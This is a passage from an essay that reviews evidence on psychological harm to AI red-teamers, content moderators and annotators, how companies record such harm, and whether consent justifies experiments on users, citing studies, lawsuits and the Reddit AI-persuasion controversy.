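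Actors are a better comparison, since nobody gets hurt on stage. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas or confused their characters' thoughts with their own. Some who played patients with depression for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms. These individual cases show that a role can affect someone after the performance ends, but not how often it does. The closest comparison might be soldiers who play the enemy in war games, the exercise that gave red-teaming its name, but the paper cites no research on how they fare.

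The evidence about virtual victims comes from a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In the original, published in 1963, an experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man who was only pretending to receive them. In 2006, Mel Slater and colleagues repeated it in virtual reality, asking participants to shock a computer-generated woman whenever she gave a wrong answer in a word-memory task. According to Pendse and colleagues, the participants showed physical and behavioral signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. Those who dealt with her only through text also showed stress, but less.

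The experiment is good evidence against the idea that red-teamers must be safe because they know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't show that they suffer moral injury. Much red-teaming happens in text, which produced the weaker reaction, and stress during an experiment may pass within minutes, whereas moral injury lasts. The woman in the experiment was also the victim, while a chatbot that writes a threat is more like an accomplice, and the person threatened is usually imaginary. People cry at films about characters they know are invented, so a reaction to fictional suffering doesn't show that causing it is worse than watching it.

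How far red-teamers take part in creating harm depends on the assignment. Some testers look for bad tax advice. Others review the results of automated attacks. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), this exposes them to much the same material as attacking a model by hand. In *AURA*, a study of people who do this work, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) quote a red-teamer who ran prompts from a prepared list and found it reassuring to think "okay, I didn't come up with this." The remark is slight evidence that taking part in creating harm can be distressing in itself, because the answers would be equally unpleasant to read whoever had written the prompts.

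The argument is strong enough to justify inexpensive precautions and checking whether red-teamers suffer the injury it predicts. It can't show how common or severe that injury is among them, because its evidence comes from people in other jobs.

### What red-teamers report

The best-known personal account of red-teaming is a January 2024 essay in *The Boston Globe* by Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specializes in AI governance. They expected to remember a "dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair" for far too long, and described a deep emotional toll from hours of such work. They also raised the worry that being good at the job reveals a "sinister" imagination. The Boston radio station WBUR (2024) later interviewed them for a segment on red-teamers who want more support. Two people who chose to write about their distress can't show how common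 it is, but their account shows that the work can upset people who know what they are doing and why.

In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 moderators, data labelers and red-teamers and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming, usually alongside other work. One interviewee had to "dive into white supremacist blogs", learn how people wrote there and bring that language back to the team. The researchers concluded that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made it produce.

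That conclusion comes from interviews, and the study reports no measurement of it. The survey's symptom figures combine all three jobs, so they are weak evidence about the nine red-teamers. The reported symptoms were also fairly mild. The average rating for sleep was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. Pendse and colleagues cite this study and the *Globe* essay when they write that red-teamers report nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. Some red-teamers may well have all of these, but the survey can't show how many.

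In follow-up workshops, Zhang and colleagues asked 14 content workers whether the problems the researchers had identified were accurate. Moral injury was among the three problems the workers agreed with least. But only one participant identified as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence against moral injury in red-teaming. The survey evidence for it is also weak.

Anthropic's early red-teaming study seems to point the other way. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports on 324 American crowdworkers who made almost 39,000 attempts to get a model to behave badly. At each turn, a worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so a set of five four-turn conversations meant reading 40 replies. From surveys and informal feedback, the researchers concluded that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

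The only wellbeing scores they published come from a different task. Fifteen people who reviewed transcripts of finished attacks filled in 49 questionnaires, rating how far the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were low for unpleasant feelings and somewhat higher for most of the others:

| Feeling | Average rating (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Upset | 0.31 |
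| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Determined | 0.98 |
| Attentive | 1.73 |

An average can hide a few bad reactions. If four of the 49 ratings for "upset" had been at or near the top of the scale and the rest had been zero, the average would still be about 0.31. The researchers also sent the questionnaires by hand through a chat channel and got sporadic replies, so someone who had a bad day might not have answered.

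The reviewers read attacks written by other people, which makes their job closer to annotation. Ganguli and colleagues considered reviewing potentially riskier than attacking and gave it only to workers they knew better. They don't explain why, but attackers could choose their own subjects, while reviewers had to read whatever others had written. If reviewing was riskier, control over the subject may protect people more than acting as the attacker endangers them.

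Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied the red-teamers themselves in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to those from the capital's top universities. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that prejudice and filled in questionnaires before and after.

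The 20 participants' distress and negative emotions both rose. Each average rise was about one standard deviation of the participants' individual changes, which psychologists count as a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and felt that others valued their group less, but their personal self-esteem did not change measurably. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again.

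The interviews suggest that red-teamers can be hurt both by reading harmful output and by trying to provoke it. One woman felt that "the whole world is speaking to me" when a chatbot insulted graduates like her, a reaction she could have had from reading the insult alone. Another felt guilty because she had to write prejudiced messages that conflicted with her values and invent experiences she had never had. A man whose attacks all failed was ashamed of having tried to make the chatbot call him inferior. His case fits the theory of Pendse and colleagues especially well, although at least one of the replies he received was insulting.

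Kim and colleagues had no comparison group that only read the insults, so they couldn't measure how much of the distress came from provoking the insults. They also didn't measure distress again later. They offered information about free counseling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would have half the participants provoke harmful answers while the other half read the same answers, then test both groups that day and a month later.

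### Why Anthropic's workers may have felt better

Freedom to choose a subject is one likely reason. Ganguli and colleagues told workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and required no particular topic, so someone who had lost a friend to suicide could avoid that subject and ask about burglary instead. Kim and colleagues gave everyone the same subject, a prejudice that the participants had suffered themselves.

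The type of content probably matters too. Anthropic's workers read text, while the face that Selinger and Leong describe appears to have been a picture. Voice could make testing harder still. Pendse and colleagues point out that moderators find sound particularly disturbing and often turn it off, which someone testing a spoken conversation can't easily do.

The effect of long exposure is harder to judge. Anthropic's crowdworkers could finish a set of five conversations in half an hour or less and then stop, but about 50 of them carried out some 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each over about seven months. Their staying doesn't prove that the work was harmless, because people who disliked it could have left after the first set. Employees who dislike red-teaming, by contrast, may have to change jobs to stop doing it.

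The studies' findings may also differ partly because of the questions they asked. Ganguli and colleagues quote workers who called the tasks "so fun", while the Korean participants were distressed and still wanted more time. Enjoyment and distress can occur together, so a study has to measure both, preferably before and after the work.

The Korean study found a large rise in distress within 45 minutes, even though participants were paid, willing, well informed and free to stop at any time. That makes it risky to recruit people for their experience of prejudice, and the people whose knowledge a company most needs may be the ones most hurt by the work. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team of white men shouldn't test a feature alone,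 but also warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have lasting effects.

### Staff, experts, crowdworkers and volunteers

Among red-teamers, employees probably have the most exposure to harmful content. The red-teamers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues all worked for a company in some capacity, and they spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, in stretches of about an hour and a half. That is far more than a volunteer spends at a weekend event, though less than most people in the survey, 61% of whom spent 30 to 40 hours. One red-teamer said the team's testing sessions were "always overbooked".

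Everyone in the survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 72% of the whole group. One said the effects weren't bad enough to need it. Another said wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors", meaning people employed through an outside contractor. People who do the same testing on the same team may therefore get different care.

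Invited experts usually work project by project in an area the company assigns, so they have less choice of subject than Anthropic's crowdworkers had. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI recognizes the need for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of its external red-teaming. But short contracts rarely include health insurance, and symptoms can appear after the contract ends.

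Experts and employees often have to agree to keep the flaws they find secret. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may still let testers discuss their feelings, even with testers from other companies. But it would be hard to explain a nightmare to a friend without describing what the model produced.

Anthropic's crowdworkers seem to have had looser confidentiality rules, since the company told them it might publish their transcripts anonymously, and later did. For support, the 17 from the freelancing site Upwork shared a chat channel with the researchers and one another. The 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk got warnings and advice, such as to take a walk or talk to a friend between sessions, but had no such channel.

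Volunteers can usually leave immediately and may spend only an hour or so on the task, but they have no employer to turn to if something they saw troubles them later. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the question of whether the public is being protected or is "a resource being used". No study described here measured how volunteers at such events felt afterward, so the main reason to expect little harm is their low exposure.

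The Korean participants had more protection than any of these groups seems to get. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, assigned researchers trained in counseling psychology to watch for distress, and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. Giving hundreds of testers such close attention would be expensive for a company.

### Safeguards borrowed from other professions

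Pendse and colleagues looked to four professions with similar work for ways to protect red-teamers. Actors play malicious people, therapists think through harm, conflict photographers document it, and moderators see it repeatedly.

| Profession | What its members do | Version for red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Step out of the role after a performance and talk about how it felt | Use a separate username and chat program for testing, and hold group discussions afterward |
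| Therapists | See their work as part of a larger cause and take on varied cases | Think of testing as a shared effort to protect users, and rotate between projects |
| Conflict photographers | Watch for personal warning signs and use small rituals before and after viewing | Cut exposure when sleep, mood or drinking changes, and imagine putting on a raincoat before starting |
| Content moderators | Shrink images, mute the sound and talk to colleagues | Soften the output where possible, and talk to paid peers, including former moderators |

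Other proposals would require more from employers. Companies could hire staff who know the work well enough to notice when a tester is struggling. They could also keep counselors independent, because some moderators feared that what they told counselors would get back to their bosses. Companies could tell testers which safety features resulted from their findings. Pendse and colleagues also suggest an organization, modeled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could bargain for paid recovery time and help contractors get health insurance.

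No study appears to have properly tested any of these measures on red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues only propose them. Ganguli and colleagues used warnings, breaks and previews that let reviewers skip a transcript, but didn't compare workers who had these protections with workers who lacked them. Kim and colleagues offered everyone a guided meditation and a debriefing, but took their final measurements before both, so the results can't show whether either helped. The 14 workers in Zhang and colleagues' workshops broadly supported eight recommendations, including honest job descriptions and flexible support. This is useful evidence of what workers want, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations would help them.

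The best safeguard depends on what causes the harm. Separate usernames and prepared prompts should help if red-teamers are harmed by playing a malicious person, but will do little if the harm comes from the output itself. Blurring images or muting sound would work better in that case. Shorter sessions should help either way, so employers have good reason to start with them while the cause remains uncertain.

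Telling red-teamers that their work matters could help them come to terms with what they have written, but it could also keep them at the job after they should have stopped. Several of the Korean participants felt proud and hurt at the same time, and one said that "these wounds have to accumulate" for AI to become more ethical.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams also count a chatbot's good responses as achievements. Some of their participants were relieved, even moved, when the chatbot refused to insult them, but in the exercise this counted as a failed attack. Recording such answers as successes would take little effort and give developers examples of good replies.

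## What health studies and company records show

There is no reliable count of the people harmed while AI systems learn from them. Health researchers have mostly studied content moderators, whose work only partly serves AI training. Companies that experiment on users mainly record how much people use a product and whether they like it.

### Surveys of content moderators

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large surveys of moderators. The researchers advertised it through professional networks and social media and asked moderators to pass the link to colleagues. Of the 213 people who started the survey, 188 completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week. The questions cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. Each answer scores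 from 0 to 4, so the total can reach 40.

Only 6.9% of the moderators scored in the healthy range. Most of the rest reported low or mild distress, but 34.6% of all the moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Those who saw distressing material every day had higher distress scores than those who saw it less than once a month.

That pattern is consistent with the material doing harm, but moderators estimated their own exposure, and someone who is already depressed may find more of the day's work distressing. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and feeling bad about taking breaks. Good working conditions may protect people, but distress may also make them feel unsupported and guilty about resting.

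Nobody knows how many moderators saw the advertisement and ignored it, and moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying a single international entertainment company. About 80% of its roughly 200 moderators took part, and 24.4% of participants had moderate-to-severe scores. This rate may be lower because self-selection inflated the first result, but these moderators were also younger, more often male and mostly in Asia, and they received the survey through their employer.

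Daily exposure was again associated with more distress. Of the 46 people who saw distressing material every day, 16 (35%) scored 10 or below, the questionnaire's non-clinical range, compared with 75 (66%) of the other 114.

The results from Africa are much worse. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators recruited through online moderator groups. On the CORE-10, 55% scored about 20 or more. Spence and DeMarco seem to have used a lower cutoff, since "moderate" distress starts at 15, so the gap between the two groups is even wider than the percentages show.

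Many of these moderators also had expired work permits, low pay and little job security. In the study's statistical model, moderators exposed several times a day scored about 5.4 points higher than those rarely exposed. Former moderators without another job scored 4.1 points higher than those who had found one. Unemployment may therefore matter nearly as much as the content, although distress can also make it harder to find work.

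### What a survey without a baseline can establish

None of these surveys measured people's health before they became moderators, so they can't show how many would have been well in a different job. The results can still show how many moderators need help now, which is reason enough for an employer to offer it.

Spence and DeMarco mention an earlier study in which 17.2% of students had moderate-to-severe scores. Students differ from moderators in age, income and much else, so the comparison is rough. If the moderators would otherwise have scored like students, about 28 of the 160 would have scored that high without the job, and the job would account for only 11 or 12 of the 39 who did.

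The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Spence and DeMarco put the general population's average CORE-10 score at 4.7, whereas Abdelkadir and colleagues put it at 9.9. The average at Spence and DeMarco's company was 10.7, which is more than double the first figure but only 0.8 points above the second.

Surveys of current staff can also understate the harm, because people who are badly affected may already have left. Among the TikTok moderators in the African survey, the 34 who had left scored an average of 21.1, compared with 17.2 for the 44 still working. The difference could reflect lasting damage, as Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret it, but distressed people may also be more likely to leave, and losing an income is itself distressing. Only a study that followed the same people from before their first shift until after their last could separate these explanations.

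*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* follows moderators for 18 months, but all of them were using a psychological support program designed for the job, and many moderators have no comparable support.

### A study with a comparison group

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labeled ordinary data or worked in technical support. The two groups had similar pay, hours and education. This comes close to a real-world comparison between a shift spent on descriptions of abuse and one spent on photographs of furniture.

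Participants filled in questionnaires and then spoke to trained clinical interviewers. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the cutoff for a probable diagnosis on the PTSD questionnaire, but only one met the criteria in the interviews. PTSD symptom scores on the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the moderators and the comparison group.

The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms at an average of 5.6 out of 80, against 0.04 for the comparison group, but part of this difference seems to come from the method. They rated symptoms only in people who had been through an event that counts as a trauma. All 19 moderators had, because seeing such material at work counts, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group had. The other 25 apparently scored zero automatically.

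The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the comparison group did. Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group, though some of the moderators' episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in current mood disorders. Hazardous drinking was reported by 38% of the comparison group and 11% of moderators.

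These figures are very imprecise because the sample is so small. One case among 19 moderators is compatible with a true PTSD rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%. Still, the gap between the questionnaire and interview results is a reason for caution about larger surveys. Gauthier and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 166 moderators working for contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and 25.9% scored above the same PTSD cutoff. Far fewer might have been diagnosed with PTSD in interviews.

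Microsoft paid for the research but, according to the paper, had no part in its design, analysis or publication.

### The diagnoses filed in Kenya

The most severe findings come from the lawsuit that former Facebook moderators brought in Nairobi. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined the moderators, and more than 140 were diagnosed with PTSD or other conditions. A law firm filed his reports with the court on December 4, 2024, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024).

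Of the 185 people in the case, 144 volunteered for assessment (le Grange, *Kenya*, Firstpost, 2024). The medical reports classed 81% of those assessed, or about 117 people, as having severe PTSD symptoms, according to *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*. Even if none of the other 41 had severe symptoms, the rate among all the claimants would be 63%.

A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence about an individual than an online questionnaire. But people who sue over psychological injuries are more likely than their colleagues to have them, so the 81% can't be applied to moderators in general. The claimants also had a financial interest in the result, and they had lost their jobs. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said many were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.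 This is good evidence that the illness lasted, but it doesn't show how much the videos contributed compared with the dismissals and the year that followed.

The diagnoses show that serious illness among moderators goes beyond a few isolated cases. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), doctors at a Barcelona hospital describe a moderator with PTSD, but a single case can show only that the injury is possible.

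### Why the questionnaires fit badly

In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) looked for better ways to measure reviewers' mental health. From 1,673 papers, they selected 143 that tested psychological questionnaires in related occupations, such as nursing and social work, and examined 12 questionnaires that researchers might adapt.

Most of the 12 scales are written for workers who have clients. The Vicarious Trauma Scale, for example, includes a question about whether people sometimes feel helpless to assist their clients as they would like. A moderator watching a recorded assault has no client and usually can't help the victim. Some moderators would answer "no" because the question doesn't apply, and that answer would count as a sign of health.

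Four of the eight items on the same scale are about the work itself, including whether it exposes people to distressing material. Someone who sees more of this material therefore gets a higher trauma score even without symptoms, so the scale is nearly useless for finding out whether exposure causes trauma or whether reducing exposure helps.

Researchers have also rarely tested these questionnaires in the countries where much of the work takes place. People in some cultures may interpret a question differently or be more reluctant to admit distress. Gonzalez and Matias therefore strongly discourage using scales to compare countries when nobody has validated them for that purpose.

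Abdelkadir and colleagues compare their African average of 21.9 with the 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company. They note that an earlier study found the longer version of the CORE-10 acceptable in Kenya, but their own participants came from 12 countries. Differences in how people interpreted the questions probably don't explain all of such a large gap. But the African survey reached people through moderators' groups and included many who had lost their jobs, while Spence and DeMarco's covered most of the current staff of one company, so the comparison can't show how much worse moderation is for people's health in Africa.

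Despite these problems, Gonzalez and Matias recommend testing improvements to the work while better questionnaires are still being developed. For instance, an employer can compare two break schedules within one office even if nobody can yet compare workers in Nairobi with workers in Manila.

### From moderators to annotators and red-teamers

The findings apply best to annotators who label real videos of violence for hours a day. These annotators do much the same work as moderators, and it makes little difference to them whether the label removes a post or trains a classifier.

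Studies of content moderators apply less well to people who rate a chatbot's answers. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual allows a diagnosis of PTSD after repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events through a screen if the exposure is part of someone's job. A moderator who watches a real killing meets that condition. An annotator who reads about a killing that a chatbot made up may not, because the killing never happened. The annotator could still have nightmares or become depressed, so a study that counted only PTSD might miss the harm.

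Gonzalez and Matias note that people who evaluate AI systems may not know that the material they see is artificial. An annotator who believes a generated picture of an injured child is real may react just as a moderator would to a real one.

The moderator studies didn't measure how red-teamers are affected by provoking the output themselves. Gauthier and colleagues warn that red-teaming could cause similar problems because it combines repeated exposure with pressure at work and poor support. Their prediction is reasonable, but they studied no red-teamers, and the interviews and small experiments with people who do the work can't show how common these problems are.

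### What companies record about users

Companies have far more data on users than on workers, but most of it is about the product. The tests described earlier mainly measured things like plays, hearts, ratings and usage.

An average of such figures can make harm look like success. Suppose a million people use a chatbot for an average of 20 minutes a day, and a new version leads 500 of them to use it for five hours a day. The average rises by about eight seconds. If another 500 people find the new version so upsetting that they quit, the average falls by about half a second. The company would see a small improvement, although a thousand people might be worse off.

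When someone stops using an account, the log doesn't show whether that person lost interest or was hospitalized. Medical researchers try to find out what happened to patients who drop out of a trial, because excluding them can make a harmful treatment look safe. A company that measures only active users risks the same error, because it excludes everyone who has left.

Companies publish an even narrower range of research. Spence and DeMarco suggest that they keep research private because publication may help competitors, damage a company's reputation or give plaintiffs evidence. They cite Facebook's 2014 study of emotional contagion, in which the company made some users' feeds more positive or more negative to see how their emotions changed. The hostile public reaction gave other companies good reason to stop publishing such experiments, whether or not they stopped running them.

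Developers publish *system cards*, reports on the testing and risks of a new model. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o describes the work of more than 100 outside red-teamers, and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refers to wellness standards for the crowdworkers who help to train and test its models. Neither card reports how many testers or workers became distressed, or how many users were harmed in experiments. Both focus almost entirely on harm the finished model might do. They report how often a model gave dangerous answers, but not what happened to the people who read them. Later cards may include more.

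OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania is an important exception, because it counts people rather than answers. But it doesn't compare users who received different versions of ChatGPT.

### Why injured workers are missing from the records

Non-disclosure agreements keep many workers from describing what they do. Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that they could not name the platform, the office's location or the kind of content they reviewed. The researchers did not recruit any current Meta moderators, because Meta had moved the work to a secret site and might have been watching for participants. Lawsuits can make some of this public. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* used court records, affidavits and confidentiality agreements to investigate the claims of 30 former workers in Kenya.

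According to Gonzalez and Matias, clinical psychologists have reported that companies hired them to check on the health of their contractors' workers, but none of the results are public. Even the companies may not get an accurate picture, because workers who doubt that a company counselor will keep what they say private are unlikely to admit how bad they feel. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 49 of 159 moderators had at least some concern about the confidentiality of the wellbeing service, and those moderators were more distressed on average. Some of the African moderators said counselors had passed private information to managers.

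Official injury statistics miss many of the same people. In the United States, employers must log work-related injuries to their employees and to other workers they supervise day to day. No employer logs injuries to a self-employed annotator working from home, and an AI company doesn't have to log injuries to workers whom a contractor supervises. An employee's mental illness counts only if the employee volunteers a qualified health professional's opinion that it is work-related. The logs therefore leave out employees who can't afford a psychologist or don't want their employer to know about the illness.

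Many workers also leave before anyone could detect a slow-developing illness. About three-quarters of the moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco studied had been in the job for two years or less. If symptoms appear after the contract ends, the employer has no routine way to learn of them. A South African woman who had moderated for Meta in Kenya told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the only help available after she went home was a Kenyan telephone number, which she couldn't afford to call.

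Companies can also move the work to another country, where a new contractor starts with no former employees and no history of injuries. Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

### What clinical trials record

In a drug trial, an *adverse event* is any medical problem that a participant has after starting treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. Researchers record the event first and investigate the cause afterward, because a single heart attack may look like bad luck even if the drug caused it. The link may become clear only when they compare cases and find, for example, that nine of the ten patients who had heart attacks were taking the new drug.

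US rules require a trial's sponsor to notify the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days of a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. Many large or risky trials also have a *data monitoring committee*, a group of independent experts who can see the results for each treatment while the trial is running. They can recommend stopping the trial if one group is doing much worse. The people running the trial usually can't see those results, so their hopes for the drug are less likely to affect the decision.

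By contrast, the OpenAI managers who saw the results of the ChatGPT test also decided whether to release the new version. A committee that saw only the same ratings and usage figures would not have helped much. It would have needed a record of harm like the following.

| What to record | Users in a test | Annotators and red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Number given each version | Number of workers, including contractors and freelancers |
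| Amount of exposure | Time spent with each version | Hours spent on each kind of harmful material |
| Starting point | Signs of distress before the test | A health questionnaire before the first shift |
| Harmful events | Signs of a crisis, complaints, wrongful penalties | Diagnoses, sick leave, requests to stop a task |
| Uneven effects | Results for the heaviest and most vulnerable users | Results for each team and contractor |
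| Follow-up | Contact with a sample of users, including some who left | Questionnaires six and twelve months after leaving |
| Independent review | Outsiders who can recommend ending the test | Outside clinicians who can recommend ending a task |

The comparison with medicine has limits. Trial patients have agreed to let doctors ask about their health, but most people in an A/B test don't know they are in one. Searching their conversations for signs of a crisis could itself invade their privacy, and following up everyone who saw a new button would be excessive. A full record makes sense only when a test could plausibly cause serious harm, as a change to a chatbot's personality could.

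A small test can also miss rare harms. As a rule of thumb, if 3,000 people try a new version and none has a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Among 500 million weekly users, that would be 500,000 people. The company would have to keep recording crises after the release to detect rarer harms.

The workers' health record would be easier to start. People leave these jobs so quickly that a contractor could have baseline health data for most of its workforce within about two years if it gave every new recruit a health questionnaire before the first shift.

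## Whether consent, pay or benefit can justify the harm

A complete record of who gets hurt would not show whether a company was wrong to take the risk. The company might answer that people agreed to the risk, that it paid them to bear it, or that the knowledge gained justified the harm. How good these answers are depends on whether the injured person was a user, an annotator, a red-teamer or a bystander.

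### What counts as informed consent

*The Belmont Report* divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. People must learn what will happen to them and what could go wrong, understand it, and agree without threats or improper pressure. They must also be free to stop. Asking for consent is partly a matter of respect. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* reports that the scholar Stéphane Baele connects missing consent with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means to an end.

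Terms of service rarely meet these conditions. A clause about using data "to improve our services" doesn't warn users that next week's chatbot may flatter them more than this week's. Few people read such clauses, and the only way to refuse is to give up the service. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) criticizes researchers who assume that users consented to an experiment by accepting a platform's terms.

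Lack of consent hardly matters for a trivial test. Asking Spotify's listeners to approve every random mix of podcasts would bother them more than the mixes do. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* regards the risk of A/B tests on social media as usually minimal. For sensitive topics or possible deception, it recommends a platform that researchers control, where they can ask for consent or at least debrief people by explaining the experiment afterward.

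### Two experiments on people who didn't know

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to study emotional contagion. It left out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another, then counted the emotional words people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The differences were about one word in a thousand. The researchers published the results in 2014 and treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

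After the backlash, several companies stopped working with academics on experiments, according to Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview with the psychologist Uri Simonsohn. The average effect was too small to worry about, but an average doesn't show how a gloomier feed affected the most fragile users. If one user in twenty was depressed that week, the experiment included about 34,000 depressed people.

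The second experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. For some replies, a language model first read up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

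By the forum's own scoring system, the personalized replies changed the poster's mind 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies based only on the post and 3% for ordinary human replies. Guessing people's private characteristics therefore made the replies barely more persuasive. These figures come from 478 posts, because the researchers dropped the other 583, which had later disappeared. The results would therefore also leave out anyone who deleted a post because the exchange upset them.

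Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) includes a complaint from the forum's moderators that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, so one of them presumably read and approved the invented story of a rape. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

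The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to 'stricter review'* reports that the researchers had ignored recommendations from the ethics committee that reviewed their plan, and that the university promised stricter reviews. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

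The Zurich experiment raises the same question about consent, although any harm it caused wasn't strictly learning-time harm, because the researchers wanted to measure persuasion, not improve a chatbot. *The Belmont Report* allows researchers to withhold information only if the study truly requires it, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is a suitable plan for debriefing. The Zurich team did plan to tell the forum afterward, which is more than many researchers do. Straub and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing.

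The claim that secrecy was necessary is weaker. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum's discussions, without posting anything. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask first. The Zurich team could at least have asked them, and the likelihood of a refusal did not justify failing to ask. Facebook also had a gentler way to study its question. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) studied how emotions spread on Twitter by observing a random sample of users for a week. Observation gives weaker evidence of cause and effect, because people who see sad posts may have been sad already.

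### Consent at work

A vague job advertisement fails the information requirement. The employer can't describe every passage in advance, but it can describe the range, show a few milder samples, and say how many passages a worker will see in a day.

A non-disclosure agreement doesn't by itself rule out consent, since a worker can reasonably agree to keep a client's name secret. But if she signs before she learns what the work contains, her signature isn't evidence that she accepts the content.

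Consent given at the start may not last either. A worker who coped well in January may be having nightmares by June, and her earlier agreement does little to justify the harm if stopping means losing her income or, for a migrant, her right to stay in the country.

Red-teamers come closest to meeting the standard, and the South Korean volunteers met it almost completely. Consent didn't protect the volunteers from distress, but it left them with much less reason to complain of being used. A staff red-teamer whose manager assigns the topics has more reason to complain.

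Bystanders usually can't consent. A developer can't ask every pedestrian before testing a self-driving car, and the Zurich team's comments also reached people who were only reading the discussion. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* notes that political scientists have run experiments without consent since at least the 1920s, when one sent voting information to randomly chosen districts of Chicago. A community's representatives can sometimes give permission on its behalf, as the forum's moderators could have, but this doesn't bind a member who would have refused.

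### Whether extra pay makes the risk fair

People who take dangerous jobs often expect a hazard premium, extra pay for the risk. It can be defended on the grounds that a worker who knows the danger and takes the money judges herself better off, and she is usually the best judge of that. Abolishing the job would take away the option she preferred. For instance, when Sama stopped labeling violent text for OpenAI, some of its workers lost their jobs.

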